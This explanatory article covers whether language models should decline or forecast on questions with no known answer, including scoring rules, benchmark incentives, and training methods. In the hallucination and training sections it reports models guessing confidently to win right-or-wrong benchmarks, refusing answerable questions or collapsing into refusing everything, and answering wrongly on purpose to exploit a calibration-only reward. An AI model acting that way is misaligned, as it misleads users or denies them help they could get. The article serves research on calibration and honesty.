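# Whether AI models should decline or forecast when a question has no known answer

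## What kinds of question have no known answer?

Most questions that people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have answers that a person could look up. Others do not. The event may not have happened yet, the fact may be private, the thing in question may not exist, or people may disagree about what would settle the matter. A model can respond to such a question by abstaining, which means giving no definite answer, most simply by saying "I don't know". It can also forecast, giving a probability, or a range with a probability attached, for something it does not yet know.

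If a model declines whenever it is uncertain, people lose estimates they could use, but if it always gives an estimate, it will eventually put a number on something that can't be quantified. Research on abstention mostly aims to stop models from inventing answers, which is called hallucination. In forecasting research, models give probabilities, which researchers later check against what happened. Whether a model should decline or forecast depends a good deal on why nobody knows the answer.

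### Four questions

In December 2026, nobody knows whether it will rain in Rome on Easter Sunday 2027. A rain gauge will settle the question on the day. Records of past springs already give a rough estimate of the chance of rain, and a weather model will give a considerably better one in the last week.

*How many votes did Robert Prevost get on the final ballot of the 2025 conclave, the closed meeting of cardinals that elected him Pope Leo XIV?* The number is fixed, and the cardinals who voted are in a position to know it. The Vatican could settle the question by publishing an official tally. Without one, more testimony from people who were there would narrow the answer down, though whether anyone should seek it is a separate question.

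Some questions have no known answer because they rest on a false presupposition, meaning they take for granted something that is not true. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Which animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" and points out that the ornament is a fruit-like design. Anybody who looks at the trophy can see that the presupposition is false, but no evidence could identify the animal, because there isn't one.

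Many people are sure they know whether it is wrong to eat meat, but they disagree. Findings about what animals can feel, or how livestock affects the climate, sway some of them. But no observation would settle the question for everyone, because people disagree about what the evidence would have to show.

Intelligence analysts have an older version of the split between the conclave question and the rain question. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, described it in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* as the difference between puzzles and mysteries. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle because the answer existed, and Washington spent billions of dollars on satellites to find it. A mystery depends on how many factors will interact in the future, and Treverton holds that nobody can answer one, only "frame" it by working out which factors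 matter and how they have behaved before. His own medical example suggests forecasting rather than abstaining, since framing a mystery properly can produce a probability. A doctor estimates the probability of disease from the patient's history and an examination, orders tests, and revises the estimate.

### Two look-alikes

Some questions resemble these four and need different treatment. One sort has an answer that people know and this particular model does not. Yesterday's football result is a mystery to a model that finished training last year and has no access to the web, and to nobody else. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the distinction formally. Take a piece of knowledge *k*, and let *Q* be the set of question-and-answer pairs that express it. If the model gives the right answer with a probability above some threshold for every wording tested, it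 knows *k* whatever the prompt. If some wordings work and others fail, the knowledge is there but sensitive to phrasing. If *Q* has members and none of them works, *k* is "model-specific unknown". And if *Q* is empty, because no human has the answer either, *k* is "model-agnostic unknown". (The notation trips slightly at the end, since the survey starts from the set of things humans know and then has to find room in it for things they don't.)

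The difference matters in practice because a model can look up the football result but not whether it will rain next Easter. The survey found that existing refusal methods do not separate the two cases, so users get refusals to questions that could have been answered.

A question can also seem to have no known answer because it is too vague to answer until the user adds something. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Which continent is the most diverse?" There are only a few continents to choose from, but the answer depends on whether the user means languages, species or something else. Once the user specifies, it may be possible to look up the answer. No such detail would make the question about meat answerable. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when models decline to answer, makes the same distinction between questions that further detail would make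 answerable and questions that would stay unanswerable regardless.

Whether a question is answerable can change during a conversation as the user says more, and models are poor at detecting this. For *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) collected 423 conversations and labelled 1,661 points in them. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell answerable from unanswerable. Probes trained on single questions did not detect when a conversation became answerable. Probes trained on conversations did, but no better than a classifier that looked only at which words occurred. The researchers also let a probe decide when the model should hold back. Task success came within 0.08 of a version given the true labels, but did not reliably beat the models' ordinary behaviour. Most of the remaining difficulty lay in how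 models use a clarification once they have it, which suggests that detecting vagueness is only part of the problem.

### Two published classifications

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, built one of the first large collections of questions without definite answers, the Known-Unknown Questions dataset. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 such questions and explained why each had no answer, and a majority vote of three workers confirmed the category. The researchers matched them with 3,447 similar questions that do have answers. The unanswerable ones fall into six classes:

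- future (659), e.g. the top-performing stock in ten years' time;
- unsolved problems (437), e.g. whether a physical theory can explain everything;
- controversial (676), e.g. how to describe happiness;
- false assumption (520), e.g. why grass is purple;
- counterfactual (568), e.g. what would have happened if the US had lost its war of independence;
- ambiguous (577), e.g. the exact weight of a watermelon.

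No class covers private facts. The knowledge-boundary survey uses much broader categories and puts this entire dataset under things unknown to every model. Applying both sets of definitions to the questions above gives the following results.

| Question | Why the answer is missing | Known-Unknown Questions | Knowledge-boundary survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Rome at Easter 2027 | Future event | Future | Model-agnostic unknown |
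| Prevost's vote count | Private fact | No class | Model-specific unknown |
| Animal on the trophy | Does not exist | False assumption | Model-agnostic unknown |
| Ethics of eating meat | Contested | Controversial | Model-agnostic unknown |
| Yesterday's football result | Model out of date | Known question | Model-specific unknown |
| Most diverse continent | Too vague | Ambiguous | Model-agnostic unknown |

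Some humans know the conclave count, so the survey's definition puts it in the same category as the football result. The survey's remedies for that category are retrieval, editing the model's stored facts and further training, none of which would reveal a number that the people who know it have kept secret. For everything in the other category, the survey offers two remedies, refusing and asking a clarifying question. It does not include estimating, even for the weather.

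Unsolved problems also don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. A mathematical conjecture is already true or false, like a private fact, but nobody knows the answer, and the class shrinks whenever a person or model finds a proof. Counterfactuals are closer to the contested cases, because historians can offer evidence about a hypothetical American defeat but no event will ever settle the question.

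A newer classification, in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), distinguishes questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, questions that cannot be answered from the supplied evidence, and questions with a false premise. Its example of a false premise is "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" This shows that the boundary of the category is unclear, because carbon dioxide does contain oxygen and the premise is at worst incomplete.

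Amayuelas and colleagues compared each response with a list of phrases that express uncertainty, and counted a close enough match as recognising an unknown question. A bare "15 percent" in reply to a question about the future would probably not have counted as a good response. Scored this way, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reached an F1 of 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unknown questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 after training on the dataset, though its answers to questions with known answers became slightly worse. The training examples for unknown questions used the pattern "The question may be unknown because", followed by a reason, which teaches a model to decline with an explanation.

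### Questions that change class

The dataset's example of a false assumption is "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?" The label fits because Detroit wasn't elected. But the question also asks about a hypothetical, so it meets the definition of the counterfactual class too. And without the mistake about Detroit, the question has an ordinary answer, which is the city due to hold the next Games.

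A question can also change kind over time. In April 2025, the size of the next pope's majority was a future event that could be forecast like an election result. On 8 May, it became a private fact. VOL.AT's *Pope Leo XIV* then reported that Vatican observers had pieced together the rough course of the four ballots from the remarks of cardinals who took part, and that Prevost had reportedly won more than 100 of the 133 votes. The reporters O'Connell and Piqué, who interviewed numerous cardinals, according to the broadcaster KQ2, later published a book with a breakdown of the voting. The National Catholic Reporter notes as a surprise in the book that Pietro Parolin, whom many expected to lead, trailed Péter Erdő of Budapest. In about a year, the question went from a forecast to a secret to a public estimate, and a model's correct response changed at each step. A model whose training data stop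 in 2024 would still treat it as a future event.

Treverton describes the same change from mystery to puzzle in the case of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until the hijackers boarded, their plan was a mystery, and its clues were hard to pick out from irrelevant information. Afterwards it was a puzzle, and investigators traced it easily. An estimate would have been most useful earlier, while the question was still hard.

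### From "I don't know" to a number

A model that lacks an answer has more than two options. It can say only "I don't know," or it can also explain why, for example that the Vatican keeps the conclave vote count secret. It can correct the question, as with the Wimbledon trophy, or ask for clarification, as with the most diverse continent. It can hedge in words ("rain is unlikely"). It can give a range, which can be informative even without inside information. The conclave winner needed more than two-thirds of 133 votes, so he must have had at least 89, which rules out most of the conceivable answers. The model can also give a probability, such as a 20 percent chance of rain.

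Researchers disagree about where along this line abstention stops. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer but includes "a spectrum of behaviors", such as expressing uncertainty and listing perspectives without preferring one. It classes a reply that declines and then guesses as partial abstention. It also counts refuting the question as abstention, but treats reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. These two categories can overlap, since a model that replies "no animal, but there is a fruit" has arguably done both.

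Wen and colleagues also put the decision to answer or abstain into a formula. A system designer scores three things between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully. If all are 1, it answers. In between, the designer chooses how to combine them. The answerability score is a problem for forecasting because Wen and colleagues hold that a system should abstain from questions beyond what any human or model could possibly know. If a designer decides that next Easter's weather is such a question and scores it 0, the system will refuse to answer, however good the model's rain forecasts are. A middling score would leave room for an estimate.

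Automatic graders can narrow the range further. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, sorts every response into refusal, missing, answer attempt, hedge or clarification, and a response with any hedging or conditional wording cannot count as an answer attempt. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but a scheme like this would put "it could be rain, 20 percent" and "it could be anything" in the same category, though only the first helps the user decide whether to carry an umbrella.

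As Deng and colleagues argue, a model's reasons for abstaining are useful, partly because they help show whether it has recognised the gap in its knowledge or is reciting a template. But a stated reason is weak evidence of what kind of unknown the model has met. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) analysed 44 abstentions by models trained under different penalties for wrong answers. In 59 percent the model cited effort or time ("This is taking too long"), in 23 percent it called the problem too hard, and in 14 percent it described reasoning that had got stuck. The reasons were similar whether the abstention avoided an error or gave up a question that models trained under lower penalties often got right.

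### Scoring a forecast

Probabilities have one advantage over the other responses because anyone can check them in bulk. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives a set of 64 forecasts that use only five different probabilities.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
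| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Calibration is how closely the first column matches the last. Exactly 75 percent of the things called 75 percent likely happened, and the 50 percent row is close. The top row is poorly calibrated because two of the eight things the forecaster ruled out happened.

The base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases, here 30 out of 64, or 47 percent. Someone who knew only this rate could forecast 47 percent every time and be perfectly calibrated, but would lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that do not. In Kolassa's set, the average forecast was 63 percent for events that happened and 35 percent for those that did not, so the forecasts show real discrimination, though those for the two groups overlap a lot.

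The Brier score combines the two. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 75 percent scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. The squared gaps in the table's five rows add up to 2, 2.5, 5, 2.25 and 1, from the top row down. Their total is 12.75, and dividing by the 64 forecasts gives a score of 0.199. The person who always gives the base rate scores 0.249.

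Kolassa splits the score into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty, 0.249, is the difficulty of the task, which does not depend on the forecaster. Resolution, 0.061, is what the forecaster gains by sorting events into groups with different frequencies. Reliability, 0.012, is the loss from imperfect calibration. If the forecaster had replaced each probability with the share of events given that probability that came true, the score would have dropped only to 0.188, so calibration was not the main weakness.

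A model can rank events well by likelihood and still serve its users badly through the probabilities it states. Suppose a forecaster ranks the same 64 events in the same order but halves every probability. The forecaster still discriminates between events, giving likelier ones higher numbers, but the score rises to 0.253, slightly worse than giving the base rate every time.

The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) and is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with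 this property a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap lacks the property and would push forecasters towards 0 and 100 percent. Brier's original version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and old figures need halving to match today's scale. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 against 0.42 for a constant 30 percent, or 0.095 against 0.21 after halving.

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without skill. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always answers "0 percent" scores 0.01 without knowing which case it will be. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, warns about this effect with rare events. The usual remedy is to compare the score with that of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. The group also notes that a single probability is hard to verify. A 20 percent forecast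 of rain in Rome may have been good even if it rains, and only a long series of 20 percent forecasts can show that.

Scoring a long run of forecasts also requires known outcomes. Forecasts of Rome's weather can be checked every day. A guess about the conclave vote can be checked only if somebody publishes the tally, and until then anyone scoring it has to use a reconstruction, which may itself be wrong. Questions about the animal on the trophy and the ethics of eating meat have no outcome to record, so a model could answer 70 percent to such questions for years without anyone being able to calculate its Brier score.

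## When is an estimate worth more than "I don't know"?

Most of the tests that developers use to compare language models don't accept a probability as an answer. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance *q* of answering correctly, its expected score is *q* if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore never lowers the score, and it raises the score on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the one in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random.

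Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why hallucinations persist despite so much effort to remove them. Nature published the argument in 2026 under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. Their account has two stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text and some errors are unavoidable. The model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out arbitrary facts that way. If a fifth of the facts of some arbitrary type appear only once in the text, they expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of the facts of that type wrong.

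Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers judge the results with the usual tests. Kalai and colleagues imagine two identical models, except that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on every right-or-wrong test, so it looks better. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer with invented details. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) added that pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, and that later training reduces hallucination but also makes calibration worse.

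The proof about guessing covers only the incentive and doesn't measure how much of real models' confident guessing comes from grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini model got 24 percent right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. But o4-mini got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent, while the newer model got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. Per hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong.

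### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should come with a confidence threshold *t*, stated in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. A model that wants the highest score should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain.

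At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 80 percent sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75 percent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0 means no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

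*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off for a classifier that may reject a case instead of guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses λ, Chow's threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 3 again gives 0.75. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT applied the same idea by taking marks off for wrong answers, and candidates knew this when they decided whether to guess.

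Deducting a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the SimpleQA ranking and put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. If each error lost a full point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, while a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told either model the penalty for an error. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions. A model that doesn't know the penalty has to choose how readily to abstain, and no single choice is best for every penalty.

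Models have their own thresholds even when nobody sets one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured one for Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. With no threshold in its instructions, Gemma was more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39 percent. That threshold would suit someone who would deduct about 0.6 points for an error under the scheme above. Gemma adjusted its behavior when the instructions set a threshold, but it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a rise of one point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

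### When the answer can be a number

A threshold still leaves a model with only two options, a definite answer or none. Suppose someone asks whether there will be a rail strike next month, and the model has good reason to put the chance at 35 percent. Its best definite answer is "no", with 65 percent confidence. At a threshold of 0.5 it should say no, and at 0.75 it should abstain, but either way the user doesn't find out that the chance is 35 percent.

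A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score makes an abstention option unnecessary, at least where there is a usable base rate. A forecaster who knows nothing particular about the event can state the base rate, *b*, and has nothing to gain from leaving the question blank. If further evidence puts the chance at *q*, stating *q* instead of *b* improves the expected Brier score by (*q* − *b*)², which follows from Brier's formula. The gain is small when the evidence is weak, but it is never negative.

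The threshold scheme is also closely related to the Brier score. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rescale the penalty scheme so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. They then let the model state a confidence *p*, which counts as answering at every threshold up to *p* and abstaining at every threshold above it. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally, the average score is 2*p* − *p*² when the answer is right and −*p*² when it is wrong. This is the same as giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracting the squared gap used in the Brier score. The point for being right doesn't depend on *p*, so this score is proper too.

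A single honest probability therefore covers the answer-or-abstain decision for every threshold a user might have. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the thresholds don't have to count equally. A developer who expects mostly cautious users can give more weight to high thresholds, and the model still does best by stating its real confidence, as long as every threshold has some weight.

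### What a strike forecast is worth

The user is usually the one who knows what an error would cost. Suppose a strike would cost a traveller 300, and protection against the whole loss costs 60. Protection is worth buying if the chance of a strike is above 20 percent, because the expected loss is then more than 60. This traveller assumes the chance is 10 percent, which makes the expected loss 30, and doesn't buy it.

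The table compares three responses from a model. The last two columns give the traveller's expected cost if the chance is 35 percent and if it is 10 percent, as the traveller originally thought.

| Model's response | Traveller's choice | Cost if the chance is 35% | Cost if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There won't be a strike" | Doesn't buy | 105 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | Doesn't buy | 105 | 30 |
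| "35 percent" | Buys | 60 | 60 |

If the forecast is sound, it saves the traveller 45 on average. "There won't be a strike" is worth nothing to this traveller, even though it will probably turn out to be true and so score well on a right-or-wrong test. But if the chance of a strike is really 10 percent, the forecast costs the traveller 30, and "I don't know" would have been the better response.

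Suppose the chance is either 35 percent, as the model forecasts, or 10 percent, as the traveller assumed. If the probability that the model is right is *s*, following its forecast gains 45*s* − 30(1 − *s*) on average, which is positive when *s* is above 0.4. In this case, the forecast can be worth following even if it is more likely to be wrong than right, because missing a worthwhile purchase costs more than making an unnecessary one. If protection were more expensive, the traveller would need to trust the model more.

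An estimate has to be better than what the user already believes, but it need not be exact. If the real chance is 35 percent, forecasts of 25 percent and 50 percent both lead the traveller to buy and both save 45. A forecast of 90 percent does too, but a forecast of 18 percent leads to the wrong choice, even though it is much closer to the truth and has a better expected Brier score. The Brier score in effect averages over users with every possible threshold, so a good score doesn't guarantee a good decision for this traveller or any other particular user. Still, a developer who doesn't know who will ask can't aim for anything better than a good average score.

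The estimate also has to affect a choice. If the model forecasts a 15 percent chance, the traveller may be better informed but still won't buy. A second traveller, who would lose 1,000 in a strike, should buy whenever the chance is above 6 percent. That traveller already buys at an assumed 10 percent, so a forecast of 35 percent changes nothing, but a sound forecast of 3 percent would save them 30 on average by leading them not to buy. If the model mentioned only the chances it judged high enough to matter, it would have to assume which traveller was asking.

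Finally, the user has to read the estimate correctly. A traveller who takes "35 percent" to mean "no" won't buy protection and will miss the saving of 45.

"I don't know" can be useful if it sends the user to a better source. Suppose a union ballot next week will settle whether there is a strike, and protection will still cost 60 afterwards. A traveller who waits will pay 60 only if the strike goes ahead. If the chance of a strike is 35 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 21, compared with 60 for buying now. The most useful reply would give the estimate and mention the ballot. A bare "I don't know" helps only if the traveller thinks to look for the ballot.

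### Training models to abstain

This arithmetic assumes that a model can judge fairly well how likely it is to be right, and that it acts on that judgment. Researchers have tried to teach models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The simplest scheme, used in the TruthRL project, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the threshold for answering at 50 percent, however much an error would harm the user.

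Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to handle every threshold. They picked a random *t* for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and rewarded a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) under the penalty scheme. But the model abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt gave, and it refused too many questions even at a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered. They suspected that so many different thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

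He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific fault in the training algorithm, GRPO, which can erase the difference between small and large penalties. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are abstentions, which score 0, and half are wrong answers, which score −1 each at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9. After the division, the abstentions come out at +1 and the wrong answers at −1 in both cases, so the model gets the same training signal even though the penalty is nine times as large at the higher threshold. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so this happened nearly all the time.

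He and his colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, so that the largest penalties would not dominate. This time a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did respond to the accuracy requested in the prompt. When the request rose from 10 to 90 percent, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still about 9 points below the 90 percent requested. The largest shortfall was on obscure facts, averaging 38 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. There was no shortfall on school-level maths problems.

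Training with penalties can also make a model refuse every question. Che and colleagues analysed how this happens when answering every question would lose points on average, as it would for o4-mini on SimpleQA with a one-point penalty. Training then lowers *a*, the probability that the model answers at all. The reward's effect on *a* is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), and so is the effect of the term that developers add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Both effects fade as *a* approaches 0, leaving almost nothing to make the model start answering again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

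Che and colleagues found models refusing questions that they could still solve within ten training steps. Their mathematics describes a simplified model, and ordinary language models don't meet some of its conditions. They tested their larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, in a single run. Still, their proposed fix fits the argument about probabilities. They make the model report its confidence with every answer, they score that confidence with a proper scoring rule, and they apply a threshold only when someone uses the model.

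Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. Their selector estimated the probability that each answer was right and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. They tested it on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A simpler filter, based on the model's own confidence, released answers to 20.2 percent of questions, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9 percent of questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. None of the reinforcement learning changes they tried gave a consistent gain over three training runs.

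On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector did worse than a system that always abstains. It was fairly good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but Terven and colleagues had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA, and too many of the NQ-Open answers it released were wrong. The automatic grading somewhat understated its performance because it required an exact match with a reference answer. In an audit of 150 responses, 40 that the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting these errors left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and the selector's estimated NQ-Open score just below zero.

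### Training models to state their confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give an answer and a confidence together. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Wu and colleagues reached the same formula from thresholds. The 20,000 training examples came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Some of the necessary paragraphs were removed so that the model would often lack facts it needed.

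They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy barely changed (63.0 percent before, 62.1 after). On six other datasets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This is a large improvement, but an average error of 21 percentage points could still easily put our traveller on the wrong side of 20 percent. *ConfTuner* (2025) used a related Brier-type score for fine-tuning and proved that a model scores best by stating the available confidence level closest to its real chance of being right.

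The reward's point for being right matters because the model chooses the answer whose probability it then states. A model trained only for calibration can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0 percent confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets they tried.

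A point for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose only if it is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero. If the penalty is weighted by *k*, an honest answer with a chance *q* of being right earns *q* − *kq*(1 − *q*) on average. With *k* = 1 this is *q*², which is never below zero. With *k* = 2 it is *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative when *q* is under one half, so the model does better on hard questions by being wrong on purpose. On the hardest part of a modified HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was 21 percent after training for correctness alone and under 10 percent with the double penalty. On the easiest part it fell proportionally much less, from 63 to 53 percent. A model forecasting a strike can't do this, because it can't choose whether the strike happens.

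After thresholds in the prompt failed, Wu and colleagues also switched to stated confidence. They trained their 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems and compared it with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on 100 very hard ones. GPT-5 solved 68 percent and the small model about 40 percent, but the small model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the small model's confidence was higher for the right one 90 percent of the time, against 71 percent for GPT-5. Their calibration errors were similar, at 0.18 and 0.16.

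The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, the small model got about 6 percent of questions right. Training on maths had cut its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, but it was still far too confident about facts it didn't know. In Wu and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error of 0.45, while Grok-4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10, although they describe the small model as on a par with both Gemini and Grok-4.

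It isn't clear yet whether users are better off giving the model a threshold or getting a probability from it. He and colleagues compared their method, which puts a threshold in the prompt, with that of Damani and colleagues, which trains the model to state its confidence. They used a score that rewards right answers and penalizes errors at each threshold. Stated confidence scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), but thresholds in the prompt scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). The confidence-trained model also gave only multiples of 10 percent, which is too coarse for a user whose threshold is 6 percent. But a user who receives a probability can apply it to several decisions without asking again.

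All these training methods need a grader that can tell whether an answer was right, which is awkward when the right response is to abstain. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then say "not enough information" with full confidence or speculate with confidence near zero. For the question about the animal on the Wimbledon trophy, a model that answers "a lion" with 0 percent confidence scores 0 under Damani and colleagues' reward. A model that answers "there is no animal" with 100 percent confidence scores 1 if the grader accepts the correction and −1 if the grader treats it as a failure to answer.

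## What do abstention tests and developers' rules reward?

Someone has to decide what counts as a good response to an unanswerable question before a program can grade a model's response. *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, combines many such decisions in one test, and its grading instructions detail what earns a mark.

The researchers began with a shortlist of 82 datasets and kept those where declining is a good response to at least some questions. They made three more by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, a problem about cloth for a robe became "How many bolts in total does it take?" The finished test has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also includes answerable questions, to detect models that decline too readily.

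The questions fall into six scenarios. The last column of the table gives recall for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Scenario | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
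| Stale | What is the current audience score of a TV series? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor of our time? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | How many bolts in total does it take? | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

The researchers tested 20 models and concluded that the leading ones cope with unknown answers but struggle with the other five scenarios. The small Llama was a partial exception, doing best on stale questions. Scores were close to perfect on one set of known unknowns, but some were close to zero on MediQ, which asks medical questions with the patient's details removed. Size made almost no difference. The largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 68 percent across the datasets, against 66 percent for the version with 8 billion. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, averaged 71 percent.

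The "Answer unknown" category includes the questions about future events and unsolved problems from the dataset of Amayuelas and colleagues, but also requests that a text-only model can't carry out, such as translating an audio file. The researchers left out that dataset's counterfactual questions because they weren't sure that abstaining was better than speculating or hypothesising. The same doubt applies to the questions about the future, which they kept.

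Llama 3.1 8B, which also appears in the table, judges whether each response is an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to adjust the judge and tested it on the other half. Its labels matched theirs 88 percent of the time, about as often as those of two much stronger models, and it missed about 17 percent of the abstentions. With that error rate, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that they differ.

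The judge's instructions also include a label for whether the model was supposed to abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on the label will be more likely to count a response as an abstention when abstaining is scored as correct.

### Why reasoning models abstained less

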